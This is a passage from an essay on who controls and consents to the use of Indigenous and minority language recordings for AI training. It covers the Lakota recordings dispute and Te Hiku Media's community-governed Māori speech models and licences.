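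Van Maanen and colleagues draw on the anthropologist David Graeber, who observed that people who exchange goods at an agreed price "can walk away" afterwards, whereas people who share a common project have reasons to keep it going. Selling recordings therefore gives a community less influence over a developer than a continuing partnership does. Coyle adds that Ostrom's groups were small enough for members to watch one another and use social pressure, while the data economy is enormous, so more depends on whether people can trust the institutions that run it.

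Distance alone does not rule out community enforcement. Wikipedia's editors are mostly strangers to one another, yet Linåker and Runeson report that its penalties start with warnings and rise to a ban. A ban matters to an editor who wants to keep editing, but it would mean very little to someone who had downloaded the whole encyclopedia and had no wish to contribute.

A steward can try to make a developer more like a neighbour by giving it reasons to come back. The Swedish employment service that shares job adverts can require each user to have a personal key, which lets it see how much they use the data and restrict access if necessary. It introduced the keys mainly to warn users about changes that might break their software, which suggests that such a control can also be a service. The invented community could keep the recordings on its own server, or hand them over 50 hours at a time and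 check how the developer had used each batch before releasing the next. Either arrangement would be less convenient but would make the relationship last longer, though neither would help once the developer had everything it wanted.

Ostrom's theory fits disputes within the community much better than disputes with outsiders. A member who leaks a recording, or a steward who favours one family, will meet the people affected at the next funeral or school meeting. A small penalty and a trusted local panel could therefore work much as they did in the villages she studied. With outsiders, the community has to rely more on contracts, the law and control of access.

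### Open to whom?

Many advocates of open data worry about control of access. Over about 500 years, landowners and states in Europe enclosed shared fields, pastures and forests and took away communal rights to them. The legal scholar James Boyle describes the growth of intellectual property as a second enclosure movement, this time of ideas and culture. Another legal scholar, Michael Heller, has warned of an "anticommons", in which so many people hold rights over a resource that too little of it gets used. For example, a developer who needed a separate permission for each of fifty languages might drop the smallest ones.

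Hess and Ostrom also warn against treating open access to information like open access to land. Overuse can ruin an open pasture, but information doesn't wear out, so opening good information benefits more people. Contributors can also choose openness themselves, as volunteers do when they record sentences for Common Voice, a multilingual speech dataset that anyone may use. Garrido-Merchán considers Common Voice one of the clearest examples of people producing AI training data together. By this argument for openness, a community that restricts its recordings creates scarcity, and the people it keeps out may include students, teachers and speakers who have moved abroad.

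Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino, who led the work on the NOODL licence for African language data, faced this criticism when they began to argue for an alternative to standard open licences. Tarkowski defends them with an argument that his organisation, Open Future, has called the "Paradox of Open" since 2020. An open licence gives a researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company the same permission, but the company also has the computing power, capital and engineers to profit from the data much sooner and on a much larger scale. Equal terms therefore favour the user who is already best equipped, and the people who supplied the data may get nothing back.

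Tarkowski also points out that open licensing has changed before when companies found a way to use shared work without giving back. Some free software licences required anyone who distributed a modified program to share the changes, but companies could avoid this by running the program on their own servers and selling access to it. Programmers responded with a new licence, the Affero GPL, which extended the requirement to modified programs used this way. Paul Keller, whom Tarkowski quotes, similarly sees the recent restrictions on data as attempts to "shore up the commons under adverse conditions".

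Open terms also may not reflect what a community wants. According to Okorie, funders of African datasets typically require creators to give up all their rights, and many people in language technology were using open licences without fully understanding them. Omino says the communities she consulted were willing to share, but thought the current form of openness harmed them.

Advocates of openness fear that useful data will go unused, while Tarkowski fears that outsiders will collect most of the profit even if the data stay intact and everyone can use them. His argument is largely about fairness, so it does not depend on language data being a common-pool resource. He still needs evidence that restrictions help local developers, and there was little when he wrote in April 2026, because only one dataset had used the licence. The Mozilla Foundation, whose projects had supported the licence's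 development, commissioned his study.

For recordings of elders, though, a community can lift restrictions later but cannot take back what it has put on the open web. That is a good reason to start cautiously, provided the steward sets a date to review the restrictions, because in a language that is losing speakers, a speech tool that arrives ten years late may have few people left to use it.

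## Who can consent on behalf of a language community?

Suppose an elder in the invented community agreed in 2005 to let a linguist record her for a school dictionary. In 2015 the community's language committee let a university copy the whole collection for research. Now a developer wants to train a speech model on the recordings. Neither the elder nor the committee agreed to this use, because neither had thought of it.

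These three permissions may belong to different people. Only the elder can agree to be recorded. The group has a claim to decide about the collection, because 200 hours of speech reveal far more about the language and its families than one recording does. The decision about a new use could fall to the elder, her heirs or the group, and the original form probably doesn't specify which. People often treat the three permissions as one and take a signature from 2005 as consent to a use that came up twenty years later.

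### What collective consent adds

When an elder is recorded, privacy law deals mainly with that elder's permission. Under the European Union's data protection law, consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and the person can withdraw it. But the law protects only living people who can be identified, so it doesn't cover a dead elder's voice.

The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives rights to peoples as well as individuals. Article 31, which Te Hiku Media (2022) quotes in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, says that Indigenous peoples have the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their oral traditions and the intellectual property in them. Other articles require states to seek a people's free, prior and informed consent before certain decisions, such as approving a mine on its land. "Free" means without pressure, and "prior" means before the project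 begins, with enough time to discuss it. "Informed" means that people understand what is planned and what could go wrong. The people decide together, through representatives they have chosen, and they can refuse. A developer who needs an answer within two weeks to meet a grant deadline would fall short of this standard even if everyone signed.

*Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, 2025) extended the discussion of this kind of consent to data. But the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is not a treaty, and its duties fall on states, not software companies. The United States voted against it and later announced its support, but according to *Speaking Authorship*, a note in the Cardozo Law Review, it has not adopted the declaration into domestic law. Many small language communities are also not Indigenous peoples as the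 declaration uses the term.

Two sets of principles apply the idea to data more directly. First Nations in Canada developed OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Under OCAP, a community collectively owns information about itself, controls how others collect and use it, and can get access to it wherever it is held. Possession means physically holding the data, which makes the other three easier to enforce. A community without a copy of its own recordings depends on whoever has one, even if it has signed a good agreement.

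An international group of Indigenous data specialists drew up the CARE principles, which stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They cover what a community gains from the data as well as whether it agreed, and the ethics principle requires data holders to consider future uses and future harm. Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, argues that the principles also suit speakers of dialects, who have similar worries about outsiders taking or misrepresenting their speech. Neither CARE nor OCAP is a law, but a contract can make the terms of either binding.

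A committee's consent does not replace the permission of the elder who was recorded. It cannot agree on her behalf to publish the story of her divorce, for example. *The Māori Data Privacy Framework* (Clark, Kukutai and colleagues, 2025) reports general agreement within Ngāti Tiipa, a Māori sub-tribe in New Zealand's Waikato region, that digital data about ancestors, genealogy and land belong to the collective, while authority over someone's contact details or health records rests with that person. An elder's recording can involve both kinds of authority, since the voice identifies her and the story may belong to several families. The safest rule is to require permission from both the elder and the community, so that either can refuse.

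### The Havasupai blood samples

The best-known dispute over an unforeseen use involves blood samples from members of the Havasupai Tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon. In the early 1990s, they gave the samples to researchers from Arizona State University. They understood the research to be about diabetes, which was common in the tribe, but the consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. A tribal member found out in 2003, when she attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university.

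The tribe barred the university's staff from its land and sued, as did some of its members. In 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and return the remaining samples. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the form's wording covered the later studies.

Clearer individual consent forms would not have solved the whole problem, because a finding about inbreeding or schizophrenia affects the reputation of every Havasupai, including those who never gave blood. The migration research also conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins in the canyon. Similarly, a speech model that made conversations in a language easy to wiretap would affect speakers who had never been recorded. The Havasupai could stop further research by getting their samples back, but getting recordings back would not stop people from using a model already trained on them.

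### Who belongs to the community?

A group can give permission only if it knows who its members are. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, and it reported in a 2022 article that 84 per cent of the tribes' members live elsewhere. A vote restricted to residents would exclude them, while a vote of all members could let people in Auckland or Sydney outvote the villages where the local dialect is spoken every day. Te Hiku Media took its digital direction from elders and other native speakers who met at a tribal meeting place in 2013, so it relied more on fluency and standing than on a count of members.

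Ngāti Tiipa bases membership on descent. Its descendants can register wherever they live and, once approved, see material that the public cannot. In May 2024 the sub-tribe met and decided to revive its Rūnanga, a council that first met in 1862, as an umbrella authority over its collective rights. Descent works well for genealogical records but less well for a language, because some descendants do not speak it and some fluent speakers married into the community.

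If only speakers can consent, the decision may rest with very few people. *Oral to Web* (Rashid, 2026) describes a public collection of 42 language varieties from Bangladesh. One of them, Rengmitcha, has about six speakers left, all over 60. Their younger relatives know at most a few words, but they will live with whatever happens to the recordings. The project held meetings in eight regions to explain its aims before fieldworkers began recording, and later showed each finished dataset to community members for review and acceptance. Reviewers could point out mistakes and culturally inappropriate material. That is more consultation than many datasets involve, though correcting a dataset is different from voting on whether to publish it.

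Zaghouani warns that representatives may be hard to identify when speakers are dispersed. Some dialects have advocacy groups, and for others he suggests finding representative speakers through fieldwork. This is practical, but it lets the researchers seeking consent choose who can give it. For Arabic dialects, which span many countries, he recommends advisory boards with members of different ages, from several countries and from both towns and villages. Such a board can give good advice, but it has no obvious authority to refuse consent on behalf of millions of people.

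Several peoples can also share one language and disagree about it. On the Pine Ridge Reservation in South Dakota, a Lakota group called Thunder Valley wrote its own principles for collecting language data and arranged for a tribal college to store them, according to Public News Service (2023). Those principles do not bind the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, whose members also speak Lakota. If one tribe refused a developer, the developer could ask another for recordings of much the same language. A tribe can therefore speak with authority about its own elders' recordings but has a much weaker claim to decide for the whole language.

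### The Lakota recordings

The Standing Rock tribe, whose reservation straddles the border between North and South Dakota, is in a dispute over these permissions with the Lakota Language Consortium, a non-profit organisation founded by two Europeans, Jan Ullrich and Wilhelm Meya. The consortium has made dictionaries, textbooks and apps with Lakota elders since the early 2000s. The tribe was initially a partner, and Hauff's *Beyond Numbers, Colors, and Animals* describes how the two worked together on classroom materials in efforts that began in 2006.

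Delores Taken Alive, an elder who died in 2020, was one of the main speakers. Her grandson Ray Taken Alive, a Lakota teacher, gives his account in the Lakota Language Reclamation Project's *Ochethi Shakowin Data Sovereignty*. In January 2021 he put a lesson from the consortium's grammar book, for which his grandmother had been a source, on the learning app Memrise, which deleted it after a copyright complaint. When the consortium posted a recording of her on YouTube, he thanked them but asked them to consult his father, who was administering her estate, before sharing more. He says the consortium replied that it had "permission from Delores herself". In *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials* (Schafer, 2024), he also said that when he asked for recordings of her after her death, Ullrich told him he could not share them without a grant.

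Money added to the grievance. Taken Alive calculated from the consortium's tax filings that it took in about $1.35 million, before expenses, from sales and services between 2014 and 2018. Elders were being offered $25 to $50 an hour in a county where income per person was $16,449 a year.

The tribal council banned the consortium and its founders from the reservation in May 2022. In October 2024 it resolved to sue for the recordings of its members and any derivative works. Its complaint makes six claims for breach of contract and one under its 2015 Cultural Resource Code, which declares cultural resources found on tribal lands to be tribal property. Under the code, cultural resources can include "intangible resources that represent the Lakota/Dakota language".

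The Lakota Language Consortium replies in its *Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the speakers were adults who licensed their own words for payment. It quotes a 2007 release form that gave it "unrestricted permission" to copyright, use or publish the recordings in all current and future formats. It says the contract claims are too old and the code does not apply to events before 2015. It also argues that, on the tribe's reading, a member would need the council's permission to sell a traditional story, or a painting that named a Lakota river. In October 2022, after the ban, the consortium sent the tribe 12 recordings and a permanent, free licence to use them. No ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026.

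The dispute also divides Lakota people. The consortium's board chair, Tipiziwin Tolman, is a member of the Standing Rock tribe, and so is Jennifer Weston, who helped write the resolution banning the consortium, according to Native America Calling, which interviewed both. When the consortium's leaders filed a complaint against the teaching licences of Taken Alive and his wife, nine tribes, including Standing Rock, wrote in support of the couple. They kept their licences. The Oglala Sioux Tribe at Pine Ridge did not write, and Schafer reports that it had previously supported the consortium.

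Much of the argument comes from treating consent to one thing as consent to another. The consortium has good evidence that speakers agreed to be recorded and to have the recordings published. That evidence does not show that the tribe agreed to let an outside body hold the copyright in a large collection of its elders' speech, or that anyone in 2007 was thinking about AI. But the form covers any lawful purpose and extends to companies acting with the consortium's permission, so a developer licensed by the consortium could argue that the form allows AI training.

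Both legal positions would cause problems if applied without limits. If individual releases are enough, a developer could pay elders $50 an hour and collect 200 hours of speech for $10,000 without asking the community. If the tribe owns everything that represents the language, members could lose control of their own stories. A reasonable rule would let individuals decide how their own works are used, but require the group's permission for a systematic collection large enough to model the language.

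*Speaking Authorship* proposes instead that Congress presume a tribe to be joint author of materials that outsiders make to document or teach its language. That would let Standing Rock use the textbooks without asking. But under American copyright law, one joint author can normally grant non-exclusive licences without the other's agreement, provided they share the profits. The tribe would get a share of the money from an AI licence but could not block the licence.

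### Keeping consent up to date

Paper consent forms stay in a filing cabinet when recordings are shared, so communities have tried attaching their terms to the recordings themselves. Kukutai describes Traditional Knowledge labels, digital tags that a community adds to cultural material in public collections to show where it came from and how people should use it. The Passamaquoddy, a people in north-eastern North America, have labelled wax-cylinder recordings from 1890 that are in the Library of Congress. Another ten labels, called Biocultural labels, cover research data about plants, animals and other genetic resources. One shows that a community has set conditions for consent, another that the community is open to commercial use, and a third that several communities have rights in the material.

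The labels are not legally enforceable, so a steward who needs the terms to bind a developer still has to put them in a contract. They help a librarian or researcher who wants to do the right thing but doesn't know whom to ask. A program that copies only the audio loses the label, and the label for several communities does not settle which of them decides.

The permission attached to even a well-labelled recording can cover uses that its contributors did not foresee. At a July 2025 workshop on African language data, summarised in CIPIT's *Whose Words, Whose Rights?*, participants called for dynamic consent, which lets contributors change their permissions as the uses change. The invented archive could keep a register of what each contributor allows and contact them whenever a developer proposes a new use.

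Asking every contributor about every request takes a lot of time. If an archive has 60 contributors and receives ten requests a year, the archivist has to ask 600 questions. At ten minutes each, that takes 100 hours, or five weeks of a half-time job. Many contributors would probably stop answering. It would be more manageable to ask them once about broad categories, such as teaching, transcription and voice imitation, and go back to them only when a proposal fits none of these. The steward should count silence as a no, at least for uses that cannot be undone.

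Dynamic consent also fails when a contributor dies, a serious problem for recordings of elders. The family has to guess what she would have wanted, or argue with whoever holds the consent form, as happened with Delores Taken Alive. A recording agreement can avoid some of this by having the speaker name who will decide after her death. It could also specify what happens if that person and the community's steward disagree.

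### When members disagree

A community's permission rarely means that everyone agreed. Suppose 60 contributors have each recorded the same amount, and 45 approve the speech model while 15 object. The steward can leave out the objectors' recordings and give the developer 150 hours instead of 200. This resolves the objection of someone who did not want her own voice used, but not of someone who thinks the model should not exist, because it will still handle her language. To settle that objection, the group needs a decision procedure that people accept even when they lose, such as a vote with a high threshold, held after time for discussion.

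Discussion of this kind is much older than AI. About 110 years before the North Dakota Council on the Arts' *Project underway revisits century-old recordings made at Standing Rock*, a Lakota elder named Red Weasel and his peers agreed to allow the recording of sacred songs only after long deliberation. Singers at Standing Rock are now relearning songs from those recordings. The elders could not have planned the details of this project, but few people would doubt that it respects their agreement.

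Dissent is harder to handle when the group refuses and the 15 dissenters want to sell their own recordings to the developer. The group can withhold the archive and any ceremonial material that belongs to everyone. But it should be reluctant to stop an elder from selling an account of her own life, partly because the power to forbid that would make the leaders who hold it more dangerous.

Leaders may have interests of their own. A committee chair might hope for a job with the developer, or leave out families who supported a rival. A council vote is better evidence of collective consent than a letter from one prominent person, but a council can also decide without asking the people who were recorded. A language committee could exclude anyone who stands to gain personally, as the water court in Valencia does, publish the proposed terms before it votes, and let members call a second vote. Developers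 should ask to see that procedure as well as the signed agreement.

Despite leaders' fears, some speakers would like their phones to understand the language, and they may not care which company makes that possible. Taken Alive asks who gave Apple permission to include Lakota settings on the iPhone. But he also cites Keoni Mahelona, a Native Hawaiian who works with Māori, as saying that working with large technology firms could help make Indigenous languages present everywhere, provided the communities receive royalties. Te Hiku Media, which keeps tight control of its own data, likewise warns that withholding knowledge to protect it can keep it from a people's own members and interrupt its transmission.

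When a committee refuses consent, it mostly disadvantages younger speakers and those who live away from the community, who may have little influence on its decisions. The committee could reduce this harm by agreeing to a narrow use, such as captions or a keyboard, for a fixed period. It could also refuse a large firm's first offer and say which terms it would accept.

Consent forms are worst at handling withdrawal. Suppose an elder's daughter changes her mind a year after the developer has trained the model. The steward can remove her mother's recordings from the archive, stop supplying them to anyone else and, if the contract allows, require the developer to leave them out of the next version. But under European law, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, and removing one voice's influence from a trained model is technically difficult. A form stating that contributors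 can withdraw "at any time" is therefore misleading unless it also explains what will remain in the model.

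## How do Māori organisations control their speech data and models?

Te Hiku Media has avoided many of these disputes with developers by building its own models. The broadcaster trained them on recordings it collected and runs them on terms it wrote. It does not have to hand its archive to an outside firm, though it still has to worry about how people use its tools.

### A radio station with an archive

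Te Hiku Media started as a radio station in the town of Kaitāia in December 1990. One of its presenters, Cissy Midtgard, interviewed elders on many subjects, mainly so listeners could hear how they spoke. Staff also took tape recorders, and later video cameras, to important community meetings. The archive now includes about 1,000 hours of native speakers, some born in the late nineteenth century, according to Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The article appeared on the blog of Nvidia, whose chips and software the station uses.

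At the 2013 meeting at Mahimaru Marae, the elders and other native speakers agreed that the recordings should go online instead of staying on cassettes in boxes. They also confirmed the station's purpose, which *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* describes as spreading the form of Māori "unique to the homelands" of the far north. This focus on the local language mattered later, when the engineers had a model that scored better overall but misspelled northern speech.

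Te Hiku Media hosted the recordings itself, although using YouTube or Facebook would have been easier. Google's terms let the company make derivative works from uploads, and Te Hiku thought these might include AI that Google would then sell. The station also wanted to stop automated copyright checks from cutting off music it was licensed to stream. It launched its own site in 2014 and an app, Whare Kōrero ("house of speech"), in 2021. About 20 Māori radio stations now put their programmes on the platform, and each decides which of its own material people can see.

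### Three hundred hours in ten days

Transcribing the archive by hand took too long, so in 2016 the station began work on speech recognition. Staff explained the idea to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud. The elders could not supply enough speech by themselves, and the recogniser also had to understand children and people who had learned Māori as a second language.

In 2018 Te Hiku Media ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori ("speak Māori"). In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, giving the station more than 300 hours of speech. The volunteers read from a text, so each recording already had a transcript and was ready for training. They also knew what the recordings were for. According to Lee, the station collected the recordings under a licence that allows their use only for the benefit of Māori people.

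Consent is less clear for the older recordings. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) reports that Te Hiku Media builds its models only from material that people contributed "with full consent". But a speaker born in the 1890s can hardly have agreed to speech recognition, and the elders met three years before the station began working on it. For those recordings, consent presumably means that families and tribes trust the station to decide how to use them.

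*Big Tech threatens Maori language rights*, a short account by Gazibara, reports that large technology companies later tried to buy the rights to the data, but it does not name the companies. Te Hiku Media refused. Peter-Lucas Jones, now its chief executive, objected that those who had suppressed the language wanted to "sell our language back to us as a service".

The station could refuse because it was able to build the tools itself. It trains its models on eight Nvidia processors in what Keoni Mahelona, its chief technology officer, calls a "derelict, rundown, musky-smelling building". Lee gives the speech recogniser's accuracy as 92 per cent for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English. If these figures count words, it gets about 8 in every 100 words wrong in Māori and 18 in mixed speech.

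### A better score was not enough

In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), the station's staff describe how they decide whether a model is ready. Over several versions, the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000, and the share of words the recogniser got wrong fell from 27 to 10 per cent on a test set the team had compiled. But the team does not release a model based on this error rate alone. Two or three language and data specialists also read the transcripts and discuss them with the three or four data scientists and engineers. If the specialists think a model isn't ready, the team keeps working on it.

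In interviews, one version of the recogniser often dropped a second speaker's words and started transcribing again only when the first speaker returned. The specialists built a 60-minute test from radio news items, each with a presenter and two interview clips. The engineers then joined recordings of different people to give the model more examples of one speaker following another. The next version handled changes of speaker better and made fewer mistakes overall.

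It had also become worse at recognising part of the northern accent. Many native speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like "hakarongo", though everyone spells it the same way. Earlier versions could handle this, but the new one sometimes transcribed *whakamua* ("forward") as "haka mua", which is gibberish.

The specialists refused to accept this fault and held the model back. They were less concerned that the new model also confused two small words, *ko* and *kua*, because the sentence was grammatical with either. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English had strengthened the link between the sound "h" and the letter h. They added about 90 hours from the Kōrero Māori campaign, which included many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of artificial speech that switched between languages. This fixed the problem and reduced the error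 rate further.

This is good evidence that a community organisation can set and enforce a standard for a model's output. An outside developer might easily have released the version with the lower error rate, since most of its words would have been correct. The rule was easy to test because any fluent northern speaker can see that "haka mua" is wrong. A rule against disrespecting an ancestor would be harder to check because the team would have to agree on what counted as disrespect.

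### What the licences require

Te Hiku Media has written several versions of its Kaitiakitanga License, named after the Māori concept of guardianship. The station regards itself as the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings, not their owner. It promises to handle data and tools under *tikanga* (Māori customs and protocols) and to respect the people the data came from. Any benefit should go back to the source of the data through more work on the language. This is a form of benefit-sharing, but the station does not promise to pay contributors.

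Te Hiku Media does not publish everything. Its reason is similar to Tarkowski's argument about African data, that openness mostly helps people who already have the resources to profit from it. The station adds that colonisation has held back Māori innovation.

The terms differ between tools. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers an interface that lets other people's software use the organisation's speech tools. Te Hiku Media remains guardian of the interface, and anyone who submits a recording remains guardian of that recording. That person may let Te Hiku Media use the recording to improve the service if the customs attached to it permit this.

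According to Kukutai, the licence forbids using the interface for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data, or to build Māori corpora (large collections of text or speech for research or training). It also forbids anything else inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty. This last ban lets the station object to uses it did not foresee, but a user could reasonably ask what it covers.

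Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* applies to the station's online transcription service. People who upload recordings remain their guardians and can share them within their own organisation or workspace, but they may not use the service to build Māori datasets or language models. Without this restriction, a company could upload 1,000 hours of Māori broadcasts and use the recordings and transcripts to train a competing speech recogniser.

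The ban also applies to people Te Hiku Media would probably want to help. A tribe that uploads interviews with its own elders remains the guardian of those interviews, but it cannot use the transcripts to train its own model unless Te Hiku Media agrees. The station may well agree, though this still gives one Māori organisation a say over what another can do with its elders' speech.

According to Te Hiku Media, the pronunciation app Rongo records and processes speech on the user's phone, and the station receives nothing unless the user chooses to share it. If a user shares a recording, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the recording, the scores the app gave it and the user's progress data. The station can use this material to improve its models and for Māori-led research on pronunciation. By contrast, someone who uploads material to Kaituhi remains its guardian.

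Processing speech on the phone protects learners' privacy, but it also puts a version of the software on every user's phone, where a skilled user might be able to extract it. Extracting the software would be much harder if it ran only on the station's computers. For a pronunciation tool, the privacy is probably worth that risk.

Te Hiku Media calls these "living" licences and expects to revise them, which is sensible when the technology changes so fast. A developer who signed one version might dispute that a later version applied, unless the agreement provided for changes. The station also holds copyright in the wording, and anyone who wants to reuse it must ask. A New Zealand government team asked to use it for cultural material the team had helped create, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*.

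### Signing before access

For example, a company that wants to add Māori captions to its videos applies to Te Hiku Media, whose staff consider the request under tikanga. If they approve it, the company must sign a legally binding agreement not to use the tools for any prohibited purpose before it can use the interface. The company doesn't get access to the archive or the training data.

The signature matters because New Zealand law has no collective right over data. A judge might not accept that a tribe is the guardian of a sound recording, but could enforce a signed contract. The procedure also gives the station a record of the signer's name and stated purpose in case something goes wrong.

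Answering requests takes staff time. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022, updated October 2023) says that the station's small team cannot answer every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities and to people helping them revitalise their languages. A school that waits months for an answer may turn to a commercial product.

The agreement also does not bind companies that get Māori speech or text elsewhere. Te Hiku Media has raised this problem about Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual speech recogniser, and ChatGPT can already write fluent standard Māori. The station has control over its own archive and tools, but much less over how the language is used in other software.

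### A voice for Waikato

Te Hiku Media has also made a synthetic voice that reads Māori text aloud. The voice has a distinctly northern accent. University of Waikato's *A new reo Maori AI Voice*, the outline of a student project, asks what would happen if the Waikato or Maniapoto tribes, further south, wanted a voice of their own. Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the university, had wanted one for years. According to Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (2026), the aim was for young people to hear technology speak in a way that felt familiar.

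Kingsley Eng, a master's student supervised by Keegan, built the voice, which the University of Waikato announced in *A voice for the future* (2025). Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher, agreed to be the speaker and was paid. Eng used open-source software and needed only 7 hours and 45 minutes of her speech. In a test, 68 fluent speakers, including some of Katipa's relatives who knew her voice well, could tell real recordings from synthetic ones 65 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right about 50 per cent of the time.

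Keegan says that under ordinary intellectual property law the voice belongs to Katipa, but that in Māori terms it belongs to the collective, because she inherited it from her ancestors and protects it for her grandchildren. He has not released the model publicly. In May 2026 he was discussing its guardianship with Katipa's three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, because he thinks they should hold it rather than the university. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, had donated a year of hosting and computing. Google had partly funded the project, and Keegan says it set no conditions and received no share in the ownership.

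Three tribes sharing guardianship could disagree, for example if two wanted to let a bank use the voice on its phone line and the third refused, so they would need a way to settle disputes. They should also agree with Katipa on who decides how the voice is used after her death, since the model could still generate new speech in her voice.

### Storage, rival licences and pressure on government

Some Māori organisations have focused on where people keep their data. Āhau, a Māori technology company, makes a free app in which families record their genealogy, which many Māori regard as sacred, and their cultural knowledge. As Kukutai described it in 2024, the app encrypted these records and stored them on the family's own devices or on a computer belonging to their kinship group. The company had no central database.

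That makes Āhau's promise easier to trust than most privacy policies, because the company cannot sell records it doesn't have. But the same design would make it hard to train a speech model, which needs many people's recordings in one place. Families would have to choose to pool their recordings, and would then need a guardian for the collection. Āhau's approach suits material that people want to keep within the family, while Te Hiku Media's suits material they want to turn into a shared tool.

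Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori technology expert, argues that the legal side of many data sovereignty schemes has ignored traditional Māori models of property and relied on European views of Māori society. He also argues that some of the licences contradict Māori sovereignty. His alternative is a set of five licences that build on Te Hiku Media's original and also recognise New Zealand's founding declarations and the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples.

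Taiuru has a point that a licence can bring in foreign ideas of ownership along with its legal wording, but a developer in California will probably heed only terms that courts there would enforce. A licence can state its authority in Māori terms and still be an ordinary contract, as Te Hiku Media's signed agreement roughly does. A choice of licences lets communities pick one that fits their customs, but gives developers more documents to compare.

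Waatea News' *Indigenous AI Framework Offers Path for Māori* (2026) describes Taiuru's new framework, *He Tangata, He Karetao, He Ātārangi*, which is meant to help Māori communities judge whether an AI system fits their customs and respects their authority over data. A community could use it to assess a product it didn't help build.

Te Kāhui Raraunga, a trust that works on data for a national forum of tribal leaders, has directed most of its demands at government, which holds a great deal of data about Māori. The trust already runs a platform that lets tribes see some of this data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, tribes used it to find neighbourhoods with low vaccination rates.

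The trust published an AI governance framework in October 2025. In it, the trust asks for regular bias checks, clear responsibility for decisions and the ability to change or leave a system that turns out to be prejudiced, according to RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025). The trust also recommends an independent monitoring body and a public register of the algorithms that agencies use. Kirikowhai Mikaere, who leads the trust's technical work, said people had handed over data without agreeing to its use in AI.

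These proposals would apply to systems that no community licence covers, such as software that helps decide who gets a benefit. But the trust can only urge agencies to adopt them, whereas Te Hiku Media can refuse access to its own tools at any time. In June 2026 the trust was also preparing a storage network, Te Pā Tūwatawata, separate from government sites and open to Māori organisations. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) reports that the aim is for Māori control not to "stop at the server door". A small tribe could then keep its recordings in Māori hands without running its own computers.

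### Te Hiku Media and the eight principles

Ostrom's principles for lasting commons give a rough way to judge how complete Te Hiku Media's arrangements are.

| Principle | What Te Hiku Media does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits | Five named tribes own the station, and users of the interface have to sign up | Met |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Each tool has its own terms, and benefits go back into the language | Met |
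| A say for those affected | Elders confirmed the station's purpose and language specialists can delay a model, but the station revises the licences itself | Partly met |
| Monitoring | Specialists check what the models produce; Te Hiku Media has published little about how it checks on users | Partly met |
| Graduated sanctions | The station can refuse or withdraw access, but its licences set out no scale of penalties | Not shown |
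| Cheap, quick dispute settlement | Staff handle requests under tikanga, but the licences name no panel for disputes | Not shown |
| Freedom from government interference | The state funds the work and lets the station set terms, but the law recognises no collective right in data | Partly met |
| Nested bodies | Five tribes share one station, and about 20 stations share a platform while controlling their own material | Met |

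The station does best on the principles about membership and organisation, and worst on those about responding to broken rules. Neither its own articles nor Kukutai's describes the station penalising a user. Perhaps nobody has broken the terms, or the station has dealt with breaches privately. Its success so far is stronger evidence that it can build tools and choose its users than that it can penalise them.

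The scores may also be a little too low. Tikanga includes ways of dealing with wrongs, and people in Kaitāia may know whom to approach about a misused recording even though no licence names that person. But an outside company would not know, and outsiders need a written procedure most.

### What other communities may lack

The first unusual advantage is the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840, New Zealand's founding document. It upholds Māori authority over *taonga*, or treasures, and the law recognises the Māori language as one of them. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* traces the spread of tribal radio partly to a 1986 report on a language claim by the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears claims under the treaty. So the treaty helped create the stations, and Te Hiku Media's archive later supplied its engineers with data. Māori are also about 17 per cent of the population, and settlements of treaty claims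 have helped make the tribes an economic and political force.

Public money has mattered just as much. A government fund for the Māori language paid for the Kōrero Māori project in 2018. The next year, Te Hiku Media won national data science funding for Papa Reo, its larger language technology programme, which was the only community-led project funded in that round. Unlike many African dataset creators, Te Hiku Media did not have to release its data openly to get the money, so a funder's terms can decide whether community control is possible.

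The station had also been on air for more than 25 years when it began working on AI. People had heard their grandparents on it, which must have helped when it asked for volunteers. In ten days, 2,500 people signed up. That would be half of the hypothetical community of 5,000 speakers, and a new committee with no history of looking after recordings could not expect a similar response.

The in-house engineers are probably the hardest part to reproduce. Te Hiku Media initially lacked some of the skills it needed, and Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes how it worked with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, on its first transcription tool. By 2024 it had a data science team of 11, nine of them Indigenous. When the specialists rejected a model, this team could change the training data without negotiating with a supplier.

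Building speech models is getting easier in some ways. Eng's voice model needed under eight hours of recordings, and Lee reports that Native Hawaiians and Mohawk people in Canada have started speech recognition projects inspired by Te Hiku Media's. But even the Waikato voice depended on a university and a year of donated computing. A community that can't find its own engineers has to let an outside developer train the model, and then it relies much more on the licence terms it can enforce against that developer.

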